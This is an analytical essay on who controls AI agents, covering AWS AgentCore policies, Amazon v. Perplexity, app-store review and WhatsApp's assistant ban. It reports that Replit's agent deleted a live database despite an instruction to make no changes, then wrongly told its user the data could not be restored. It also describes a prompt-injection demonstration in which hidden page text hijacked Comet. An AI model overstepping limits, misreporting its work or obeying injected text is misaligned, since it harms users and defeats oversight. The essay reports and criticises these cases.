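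Even experts can write rules that do not work together. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS tutorial, describes a private bank's agent that needs approval for any trade over $25,000, needs a recent price quote, and may not trade more than $60,000 in one session. Each requirement is a separate "permit" rule. But AWS allows a request that matches any one "permit" rule, provided no "forbid" rule blocks it. If a bank installed the rules as printed, the agent could make a $40,000 trade that nobody had approved, as long as it had a recent price quote. AWS's documentation avoids this problem in its example of a spending cap by writing the cap as a "forbid" rule.

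Software can catch some mistakes of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that turns plain English into Cedar rules, then checks them mathematically for rules that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy. According to InfoQ, these checks do not work on Dogwood's history-based conditions. A company that wants to control sequences of actions must therefore rely more on testing.

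### Amazon owns the gateway

The shop writes the rules, Amazon owns the system that applies them, and the model's developer does neither. The shop can therefore change its refund limit without changing the agent's code or asking the developer. But it must trust Amazon to apply the rules correctly and to keep offering the service. Separately, Amazon, like other cloud providers, can suspend the shop's whole account.

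Changing the model behind the agent is fairly easy, because the gateway checks requests to tools whichever model produced them. Leaving AgentCore is harder. The shop can take its rules with it, because Cedar and Dogwood are open source, but the rules refer to AWS's names for gateways and tools. AWS also says its public software for running Dogwood is only for testing. InfoQ lists what a company would have to build before relying on that software, including durable records of every action, trustworthy timestamps and a way to keep one customer's history from reaching another. The shop would also need to recreate its agents' identities and reconnect their tools.

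A company that runs agents on several clouds can't cover them all with AgentCore's history-based rules, which apply to a chain of AWS gateways and agents only within one AWS account and region. In May 2026 Microsoft began testing a feature in Agent 365 that lists agents running on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and said that customers would soon be able to start, stop and delete those agents from Agent 365. This could save a company from managing three control planes. It would also make Microsoft harder to leave, because Microsoft would hold the only complete list of the company's agents.

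Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, but the fee is probably a small part of the burden of switching. Customers may have to redo work even if they stay. According to Entra Diff's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, customers who registered agents through an older interface will have to register them again when Microsoft retires that interface.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

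In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. Replit's service writes an app's code, runs it and hosts its database. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which by his account held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

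Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the model. The agent still had permission to alter and delete live data because Replit had not separated the development database from the live one. A control-plane rule against deleting live tables would have blocked the command however the model interpreted Lemkin's instructions.

Replit was in the best position to prevent the deletion because it had built the agent, ran the database and decided what the agent could reach. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let the agent plan and chat without changing anything.

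Lemkin could have kept real data out of an experimental app or stored a copy elsewhere. But he had chosen Replit partly to avoid managing a database, and many of its customers could not have set the permissions themselves. The developer of the underlying model could have trained it to follow instructions more reliably, but the developer had no way to know which database was live.

### Wang's case for the deployer's final say

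Lemkin suffered the consequences of a permission he had not set. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, considers this mismatch a general problem and cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Wang proposes that developers decide whether to release a dangerous capability and that deployers have the final say over particular business actions.

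The argument for letting deployers decide is that they know more than the developer about the circumstances of each action. If an agent is about to send a file to an outside law firm, the developer can see that a file is being sent, but not whether the client agreed, whether the firm is an approved recipient, or whether the address is someone's personal account. The same is true when an agent changes a payment system or gives a contractor emergency access. A developer that overruled the deployer would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence", because it would not have to explain the decision to the client or an auditor.

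Wang concedes that developers may be the first to notice that a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that they may need an emergency veto. Companies also differ in how carefully they supervise their agents. Wang replies that developers can set minimum safeguards, but that an individual bank still cannot rely on a uniform rule to decide whether a particular transfer is acceptable.

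Wang, who works at the Toronto company Ond Holdings, proposes a system called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which attaches a record of the rules, approvals and outcome to each action. Wang acknowledges that being close to this system could bias the paper. Most of the paper's evidence comes from policy documents and surveys, which may show that companies want more control but not that they would use it well.

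The opposing view is also less extreme than Wang makes it sound. Wang's main example is Amodei's argument that powerful models should be tested and unsafe ones should not be released. In Wang's account of that argument, Amodei doesn't ask for the power to approve refunds or file transfers. The harder disputes fall between Wang's two categories. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, for example, excluded a whole category of use, rather than withholding a dangerous model or deciding on a single action. Wang's division doesn't settle whether the developer or the Pentagon should make that decision. Where both kinds of risk are serious, Wang recommends "dual control". If that means both companies must agree, either can block the other.

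### When other people bear the consequences

Wang's principle is that whoever bears the consequences of a decision should make it. This works well for the online shop's refund limit, because the shop loses money if the limit is too high, but it works less well when the deployer gains from a decision that hurts somebody else.

If an insurer's agent rejects valid claims, the insurer saves money every time a claimant gives up. Its control plane may have perfect logs and a manager's approval for every large payment and still not help those claimants, because these systems treat refusal as the safe outcome, even when it harms a family waiting for money to repair its roof. The intelligence service in Mali that built a phone-tracking platform with Claude is a more extreme case. The people it could track bore the risk and had no say in how it used the platform.

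Wang answers five objections, but none concerns ordinary business decisions that harm outsiders. The best available reply is that the law can make the deployer pay for such harm. If claimants can sue the insurer and regulators can fine it, the insurer has a reason to be careful. But this depends on victims being able to afford a lawyer and finding out what happened, and someone whose job application an agent discards may never learn that an agent read it.

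Giving the developer the final say would not solve this. The developer cannot see the insurance policy or the damaged roof, and it also earns money from the insurer. But it can refuse to supply a model for uses likely to hurt people who have no say, such as covert surveillance. Wang's division is therefore sensible for actions that mainly put the deployer at risk. When an action mostly puts outsiders at risk, deployers need limits they cannot remove, and these should come mainly from the law.

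### Duties under the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

Most duties under the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, these are either safety components of certain regulated products or systems for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants would generally qualify, but the shop's refund agent probably would not.

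Under EU rules, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign those people, monitor the system and keep its logs. A business that builds its own high-risk agent on a rented model can be both provider and deployer. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to the companies that build on it. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

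Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this division harder to apply, because each company knows less about what the others are doing. A deployer can assign a supervisor to watch an agent, for example, but the supervisor will not know what to look for unless the provider has explained how the agent tends to fail.

Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents is non-binding guidance. Under the framework, as Wang summarises it, businesses that deploy agents should keep people accountable, divide responsibilities clearly within the company and with suppliers, and combine technical controls with duties for the agent's users. It covers ordinary business agents that the EU's high-risk rules would leave out, including the shop's. But a business that ignores the framework faces no penalty under it, although consumer and contract law still apply.

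Wang sees Singapore's approach as strongly supporting deployers' authority and the EU's as more favourable to developers. Both make deployers responsible for how they use AI, but neither gives them the final say, because neither requires a developer to supply a model for an action just because the deployer has approved it.

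## Amazon tries to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site

A business that lets its agent spend $500 still cannot give it the right to enter someone else's website. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, for letting people send an agent into their Amazon accounts without Amazon's consent. Amazon argued that this broke computer hacking laws. A trial judge thought Amazon would probably win and ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court threw out her order in August 2026.

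### How Comet shops

Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, is an optional part of its web browser, Comet. If a user asks it to find a kettle on Amazon for under $40, Comet opens Amazon's site on the user's own computer, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to type "kettle" into the search box. Comet does this on the user's computer, Amazon returns a page of kettles, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. As the law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in its analysis of the case, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

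The Assistant can buy the kettle because the user is already logged in. Browsers store cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning customer. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla employee, explains that the AI model doesn't need access to these files, because the browser automatically attaches them to its requests. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said users' passwords also stay on their computers.

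Browsers also send each site a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. Its requests came from the customer's own machine and account, so to Amazon the Assistant looked like a person shopping in Chrome. Amazon could not easily block the Assistant or apply a special rule to it, such as an extra confirmation before each purchase. Perplexity declined to send a string that would have identified the Assistant.

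Perplexity had a partial excuse. Some sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers often imitate popular ones. Educated Guesswork points out that even Chrome's string mentions Mozilla and Safari. But Amazon's published string for one of its web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, contains both "Chrome" and "Amazonbot". Perplexity could likewise have kept "Chrome" and added another word whenever the Assistant was in control. It probably left that word out because Amazon would have used it to block the Assistant.

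### From a broken truce to the Ninth Circuit

The two companies had quarrelled over an earlier product. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Customers could have trouble returning items because the orders were not in their own accounts. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms.

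Amazon noticed Comet in its store in August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises what Amazon alleges happened next. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, sent Kaba's letter on 31 October, and sued within days.

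The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she thought that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission did not change that.

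The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court vacated the order on 4 August. On 10 September it refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

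### Why the court said the user "accessed" Amazon

The hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Chesney had focused on authorisation, but the Ninth Circuit considered who had accessed the computer and decided it was the user.

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to a wire report carried by Stockopedia. The panel later held that the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and cannot be the "whoever" in the statute. That alone did not clear Perplexity, because the statute also applies to companies, and a company can use a tool to break into a computer. But the panel sided with Perplexity because the company's servers communicated only with the user's computer, which in turn communicated with Amazon.

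This distinction also let the court avoid Amazon's best precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after it ignored a letter from Facebook and evaded Facebook's blocks, much as Amazon says Perplexity did. But Power's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The panel thought Comet, though its agent is more active, was closer to a browser extension in a later case. That extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.

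The judges also worried about Comet's users. If sending the Assistant to Amazon counted as unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person who used it to buy a kettle might have committed a crime. The Act is a criminal law, and courts read unclear criminal laws narrowly.

That is a good reason to be careful with the statute, but the court's account of who acts is less convincing. When a user asks for a kettle, Perplexity's model decides which pages to open and which buttons to press. The court could reasonably have given those decisions more weight and held Perplexity responsible for them.

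The panel ruled narrowly, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling covers only the two hacking laws and the evidence so far, so Amazon could still win at trial with better evidence. The court left open whether a company would be liable if its agent had more autonomy or if its servers contacted the website directly. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users".

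### An agent that runs on the developer's computers

Suppose a second shopper wants the same kettle but uses an agent that runs in its developer's data centre. She gives the agent her Amazon password and closes her laptop. A browser on the developer's machine logs in, compares kettles and places the order, and Amazon's replies go back there. Amazon gets almost the same sequence of clicks as before, but they now come from the developer, which looks much more like *Power Ventures*.

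Meta released an agent of this kind, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon began blocking it twelve days later. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse uses a browser on a virtual machine, a walled-off portion of a server, in Meta's cloud. The table compares Muse with Perplexity's agent.

| | Comet's Assistant | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | The user's computer | Meta's cloud |
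| Where passwords are stored | The user's computer, according to Perplexity | Secure storage in Meta's cloud |
| Whose machine contacts Amazon | The user's | Meta's |
| Whether it identifies itself | No | No, according to Amazon |
| Amazon's response | A technical barrier, then a lawsuit | A block that cites its Conditions of Use |

The hacking law may still apply to Meta's Muse, because the Ninth Circuit left open whether it covers agents with this kind of design. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that Amazon turned to its Conditions of Use partly because that law "was gone". Meta (2026) says that Muse continues to work after the user closes the app, which might count as greater autonomy. But Muse asks the user before it buys anything, and Meta could argue that this leaves the user in charge. Amazon would also have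 to show that the access was unauthorised and had cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by moving the browser to the user's laptop, but this does not necessarily make the agent safer, because that browser may also be logged in to the user's email and bank. Muse, by contrast, runs on a separate machine, where a second agent must approve everything it sends to the internet.

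### Amazon's reasons, and its interests

Amazon's most serious argument is about security. An AI model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text on a page it is reading, so an attacker can hide commands in the page, a technique known as prompt injection. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser company, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Instructions hidden in the page led Comet to give the attacker control of the user's Perplexity account and to leak email from Gmail. The same could happen on Amazon, where outside sellers supply product descriptions and photos. A hijacked agent could order goods for the attacker or post fake reviews.

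The risk is real, but it does not set Comet apart as clearly as Amazon suggests. Educated Guesswork notes that flaws in ordinary browsers can do as much damage and that card fraud is probably an easier way to steal from Amazon's customers. It asks whether Amazon also worries about other browser makers that are slow to fix their flaws. The Ninth Circuit also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. A label would not stop a hijacking, but it would help Amazon find the affected orders afterwards or ask the customer to confirm a suspicious one.

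Amazon also says that agents spoil the shopping experience. Kaba complains in the letter that Comet may not pick the best price or delivery method, and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. The court called this sort of harm weak and abstract. Customers who dislike the Assistant's choices can stop using it, and those who install Comet presumably prefer not to browse Amazon's pages themselves.

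Kaba's letter does not mention advertising. Sellers pay Amazon to show their products as "sponsored" near the top of its search results, and PPC Land's *Why Amazon’s $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion. A person looking for a kettle has to scroll past these products, but an agent can ignore them. If many customers shopped through agents, sellers would have less reason to pay for the space.

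Amazon is also promoting its own shopping assistant, which it put into its search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competitors and "bombard" users with advertisements, Law360 reported. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for AI agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

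These motives don't disprove Amazon's security concerns, but they are strong enough that a court should ask for evidence of harm before accepting a ban. Amazon's evidence was weak. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the court's opinion, said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in a joint brief, warning that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage public-interest journalism and research, according to the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*. Reporters and academics also use automated tools on websites, often to study companies that don't want to be studied.

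### Agent advocates and honest labels

Perplexity's position fits the proposal in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), in which Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar call for "agent advocates" that users control, instead of agents that dominant internet companies control. They fear that agents run by the big platforms will watch people more closely and make it harder for them to leave those platforms. An agent advocate asked to buy a kettle would look for the best one at any shop and would have no reason to favour a particular shop.

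The three propose public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, open standards that let agents work with many services, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competing agents. The market rules would apply most directly to Amazon, and they would also matter for app stores and messaging services, which decide which AI products can reach their users.

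Comet only partly fits the description. Its users choose and instruct it, but Perplexity controls the model and has its own commercial interests. Kaba's letter says Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories, although Perplexity says login details stay on the user's computer. If Perplexity took money from kettle makers to recommend their products, its users would still be getting biased shopping advice.

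Srinivas wants websites to do very little policing of agents. "Agents should have all the same rights and responsibilities as real human users," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent*, and he doesn't think it is Amazon's job to monitor that. But software can act on a scale that people can't. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, compares Comet with the software in a 2007 case, which ticket brokers used to buy scarce concert seats. The brokers were users too, and their software followed their instructions. Ticketmaster needed to distinguish that software from fans buying a pair of tickets, and the company won the case.

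When Amazon asked for a rehearing, it similarly argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). A site's owner knows things that an agent's developer doesn't, such as whether 500 accounts are all ordering the same scarce games console. But the owner can use that knowledge much better if it knows which visitors are agents.

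Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but it also wants the right to block those that do. Agents that identify themselves therefore risk losing access they could keep by posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. The fairest compromise would require agents to identify themselves and stop a dominant marketplace from rejecting them without a specific reason, such as evidence of fraud or a serious security flaw. Small websites could have more freedom to refuse agents, because a shopper whose agent is blocked from one small shop has plenty of others to use.

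The labels would also have to be hard to fake. Amazon publishes the network addresses of its own crawler, so a website can check whether a visitor calling itself Amazonbot is genuine. This check doesn't work for Comet because its requests come from its users' homes. Comet would need something like a digital signature, which proves who built the software wherever it is running. Card networks are developing ways to identify agents that make payments.

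### What Amazon can do without the hacking law

Amazon can ask agents to stay away through robots.txt, a file in which websites list the programs they want to exclude. In November 2025 it added ChatGPT-User, an agent that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. But as Digiday points out, programs can choose to ignore the file. The file also identifies programs by name, and Amazon had no name to list for an agent like Muse.

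A platform can use technical blocks without the cooperation of an agent's developer. When customers sent Muse to shop, Amazon showed them a message that began "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Blocking is generally easier when an agent runs in a data centre, because thousands of customers then appear to shop from the same few network addresses. An agent on a home computer is harder to spot, and Amazon's experience in August 2025 suggests that the agent's developer may get around a block within a day. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, evading a block probably does not violate the hacking laws if the agent works as Comet does.

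Login checks are harder to evade. Amazon could send a code to the customer's phone before each purchase, or require the customer to approve the order in its own app. Either check would also protect people from hijacked agents. But it would annoy customers who have never used an agent, and a customer determined to use one could give it the code.

Amazon can also sue for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray cites the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public profiles. The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ on the hacking law, but a trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended when hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

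Amazon's customers have accepted its Conditions of Use, but Amazon would lose sales if it sued them or closed their accounts. Perplexity may be harder to bind by contract. It presumably accepted similar terms for the accounts it managed in 2024. Where it hasn't accepted them, Amazon might have to show that Perplexity caused customers to break their own agreements. Amazon could also claim that the Assistant interferes with its servers, or that Perplexity competes unfairly.

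*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The hacking claims might revive too if Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, because the August ruling depended on the finding that they had not.

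Amazon publicly compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". A restaurant that leaves a delivery app can usually still serve its regular customers. The comparison is weaker for Comet, because its users are already Amazon customers who order to their own homes with their own accounts and cards. It is stronger when an agent stores customers' passwords on its developer's machines, as Muse does. Meta says the agent cannot see the passwords, and that later in 2026 it will offer a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds. That version would answer one of Amazon's objections to Muse, but Amazon would still want Muse to identify itself and to leave when asked.

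## Apple and Meta decide which AI products reach their users

Amazon struggled to tell Perplexity's agent from a human shopper. Apple rarely has that problem with iPhone apps, because it inspects them before the public can download them. Meta similarly controls access to WhatsApp, and in January 2026 it shut out ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants.

### How an app store controls an app

A small company that builds an iPhone agent to read the user's calendar, book trains and file the receipts must first get it through Apple's review. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* tell developers to submit a finished app with a working demo account, keep its servers running, and describe every new feature to the reviewer. Apple also scans apps for malware. It can reject an app for breaking a specific rule or because it judges the app to be "over the line".

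The operating system also restricts apps after approval, which limits what a dishonest developer can do even if the reviewer noticed nothing wrong. An app may use only the functions that Apple has published for developers, may not read or write data outside its own storage area, and may run in the background only for certain purposes, such as internet calls or playing audio. The travel agent therefore can't open a rail company's app and press its buttons, as Perplexity's agent does on Amazon's website. It can work with that app only through channels that Apple has built.

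If Apple objects to an app later, it can remove the app from the store or expel the developer, which also removes the developer's other apps. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in the previous year. Removal stops new downloads, but copies already on people's phones generally keep working.

Apple also controls billing. If the company sells subscriptions to its agent inside the app, it must generally use Apple's payment system, and Apple takes up to 30 percent. The agent has to take payment for train tickets another way, because customers use them outside the app, so Apple earns nothing from those sales.

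Google's Play Store works in much the same way, but Android has long let people install apps from other sources. Apple allows other app stores on iPhones only in the EU and Japan. In other countries, its guidelines refer developers who dislike the rules to the open web.

### What a reviewer cannot see

Review works best when an app behaves the same way for customers as it did for the reviewer, as a calculator does. The travel agent's behaviour depends on what its user asks, what it reads while working, and a model that probably runs on another company's servers. The developer could switch models overnight. Apple forbids apps from downloading code that changes their features, but a new model on a server can change what the agent does without sending any code to the phone.

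Apple's guidelines partly address this by making developers responsible for any chatbot their app offers. Google similarly holds developers responsible for what their AI apps generate. These rules do little to help a reviewer find problems before something goes wrong.

"Nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude images, show how much app review can miss. They are image generators, not agents, but like agents they produce different results for different requests. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for words such as "nudify" and tested the results on AI-generated pictures of women. Its report *Broken Promises* lists 47 such apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. Many were presented as general photo or video tools. The Polish maker of a dress-up app said it had never meant the app to undress anyone,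 and tightened its filters.

Other developers hid their apps' sexual deepfake features. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of which claimed to offer everyday services such as language lessons. When someone installed one of the apps, it contacted a server that controlled whether the user saw the innocent version or a page for making sexual deepfakes. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger for the deepfake page. A reviewer who opened the app normally would have seen only the innocent version.

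Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed the rules at review and that the developers changed the web content afterwards, according to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). The news report also gives the counts by AI Forensics, the non-profit group that traced the network. The April figures in the table come from Android Authority (2026). The three counts used different methods, so they don't show whether the problem was shrinking.

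| Investigation | Apps in Apple's store | Apps in Google's store | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January 2026 | 47 | 55 | Apple said it removed 28; Google removed 31 |
| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | 18 | 20 | Google suspended many |
| AI Forensics, September 2026 | 21 | 27 | Apple removed 19; Google had removed most before WIRED asked |

An agent's developer could use the same trick, giving reviewers a harmless model and customers a different one. Stores could catch some of this by testing apps again after release, using ordinary accounts and following the advertisements that customers click. Retesting every app this way would be expensive. But the January investigators found dozens of nudify apps by typing an obvious word into a search box, so the difficulty of detecting hidden behavior doesn't excuse the stores for missing those apps.

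### Apple's rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Apple revised its guidelines to address both problems. According to Rijo, guideline 1.2, which used to cover "user-generated content", now explicitly includes AI apps that create content and mentions sexual images made without the subject's consent. Developers must filter such material and remove what gets through. Those who don't fix a violation after a warning risk being removed from the store.

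A new guideline, 2.5.19, covers apps that hide their purpose during review and reveal a harmful feature after approval. Apple will remove these apps and may expel their developers from its developer programme (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). A third change concerns apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children. Apple will also block these from the alternative stores it has to allow in some countries.

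The rules followed months of bad publicity. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) cites the January investigation and a second one in April as background. The second, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, found that the stores' own search and advertising systems led people to nudify apps, 31 of which were rated suitable for minors. San Francisco officials later asked Apple to remove eight apps, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026).

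Apple acknowledged that its existing guidelines already banned nudify apps and hidden features, and the older text did forbid "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". The new wording may make it easier to punish developers who claim not to have understood the rules, but it doesn't give reviewers a new way to find out what a server will show later. Tsai argues that App Review can only police this kind of deception after the fact. WIRED's findings, published two weeks after the new rules, support that view.

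Stricter enforcement can also hurt honest developers. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review and wrote many of its guidelines. Shoemaker says he kept them vague on purpose so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors couldn't look for loopholes. When he was there, a separate fraud team decided whether to expel developers for dishonesty, but he says App Review has been expelling them itself since about mid-2026, with no apparent oversight. He describes a notice, sent to the developer of an AI photo app, that didn't include an app name, date or screenshot.

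Shoemaker now describes Apple from the outside, and Apple may have evidence it chose not to share. But a developer cannot correct a violation that Apple won't identify. Secrecy is harder to justify here than in Anthropic's bans on hackers, because the photo app is already out of the store.

### Whether the rules applied to Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, tested whether Apple and Google would enforce their app store rules against a powerful developer. In January 2026, people on Musk's social network, X, used Grok to digitally undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Apple's guidelines ban overtly sexual material, and Google's policy bans apps that claim to undress people. Three senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published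 by Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Trump administration.

Both apps were still in both stores in late January. The Tech Transparency Project reported that a search for "nudify" in Apple's store returned Grok as the first result after an advertisement.

Apple had been acting in private. On 30 January it sent the senators a letter, which NBC News later obtained. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found both X and Grok in violation and demanded a content moderation plan. It rejected xAI's first update because it "didn't go far enough". Apple then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again, this time warning that it might remove the app. After more changes, Apple approved Grok.

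During the same weeks, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to photos of real people and blocked image generation in some places. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* cites NBC's finding that Grok was producing far fewer sexualised images than in January, but that some users could still get around the restrictions. Apple's threat probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because regulators in Britain, the EU and California had also opened investigations.

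heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* raises the suspicion that the stores go easy on rich developers with large audiences. The comparison with smaller companies gives it some support. After the January investigation, Apple removed 28 nudify apps within days. But it also warned the developers of other apps and gave them time to fix the problem, so xAI was not the only company to get a second chance.

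Apple had a good reason to keep X, which millions of people use to read news and talk to each other. Removing it would have punished them for what other users did. That reason is much weaker for the separate Grok app, because people who wanted it for harmless tasks such as history homework could have used the website. Apple could have withdrawn the app until xAI produced an acceptable version. Instead, Apple kept it available while the two companies negotiated, which harmed the women whose photos people were altering. Google's part is harder to judge, because Apple's letter covers only its own dealings with Musk's companies.

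Apple's commercial interests may have made it more cautious about removing Grok. It had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's assistant, Siri, and in August 2025 Musk accused it of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store. He called this an "unequivocal antitrust violation" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman*), and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month. If Apple had expelled Grok in January, Musk could have cited this as further evidence of favouritism. A platform owner that competes with a developer, or partners with that developer's rival, can therefore be too lenient with that developer.

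### Talk of a store for agents

In December 2026, reports appeared that Apple might open a store for AI agents. AppleInsider's *Apple is still considering an App Store for AI agents* (2026) describes a store that could exist alongside the current App Store. *Apple's next App Store could put AI agents on your iPhone* (Pandey, 2026) also says that Apple is "reportedly exploring" the idea. Apple has not announced a product, and companies often drop ideas like this.

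If Apple did go ahead, it would have to review permissions as well as features. For the travel agent, it would check whether the agent can read messages as well as the calendar, how much it can spend without asking, and whether Apple can stop it halfway through a booking. Apple would also need to test agents again when their models change. Such a store could make agents safer, because the phone could enforce spending limits much as a business's control plane does. It would also give Apple a say over every agent that competes with Siri, and perhaps a commission on each one.

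### Meta bans rival assistants from WhatsApp

WhatsApp has more than three billion users. Businesses pay to reach them through the WhatsApp Business Platform, which an airline might use to send boarding passes. OpenAI, Microsoft and others used the same platform to offer their AI assistants, so users could message ChatGPT as they would a friend.

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms. From 15 January 2026 it banned AI companies from the service if their main product there was an assistant. An airline can still use a model to answer questions about lost luggage, but OpenAI cannot offer ChatGPT. Meta decides which products the ban covers. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, which it said more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp. Microsoft also withdrew Copilot, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available.

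Meta said it had designed the service for businesses to talk to their customers, and that chatbots were straining it by sending far more messages and needing a different kind of support. This is probably partly true, since people may send an assistant dozens of messages a day, far more than most would send an airline. But Meta could have charged for heavy traffic or capped it. The ban also applied to a new assistant with a thousand users, which would not have noticeably strained WhatsApp.

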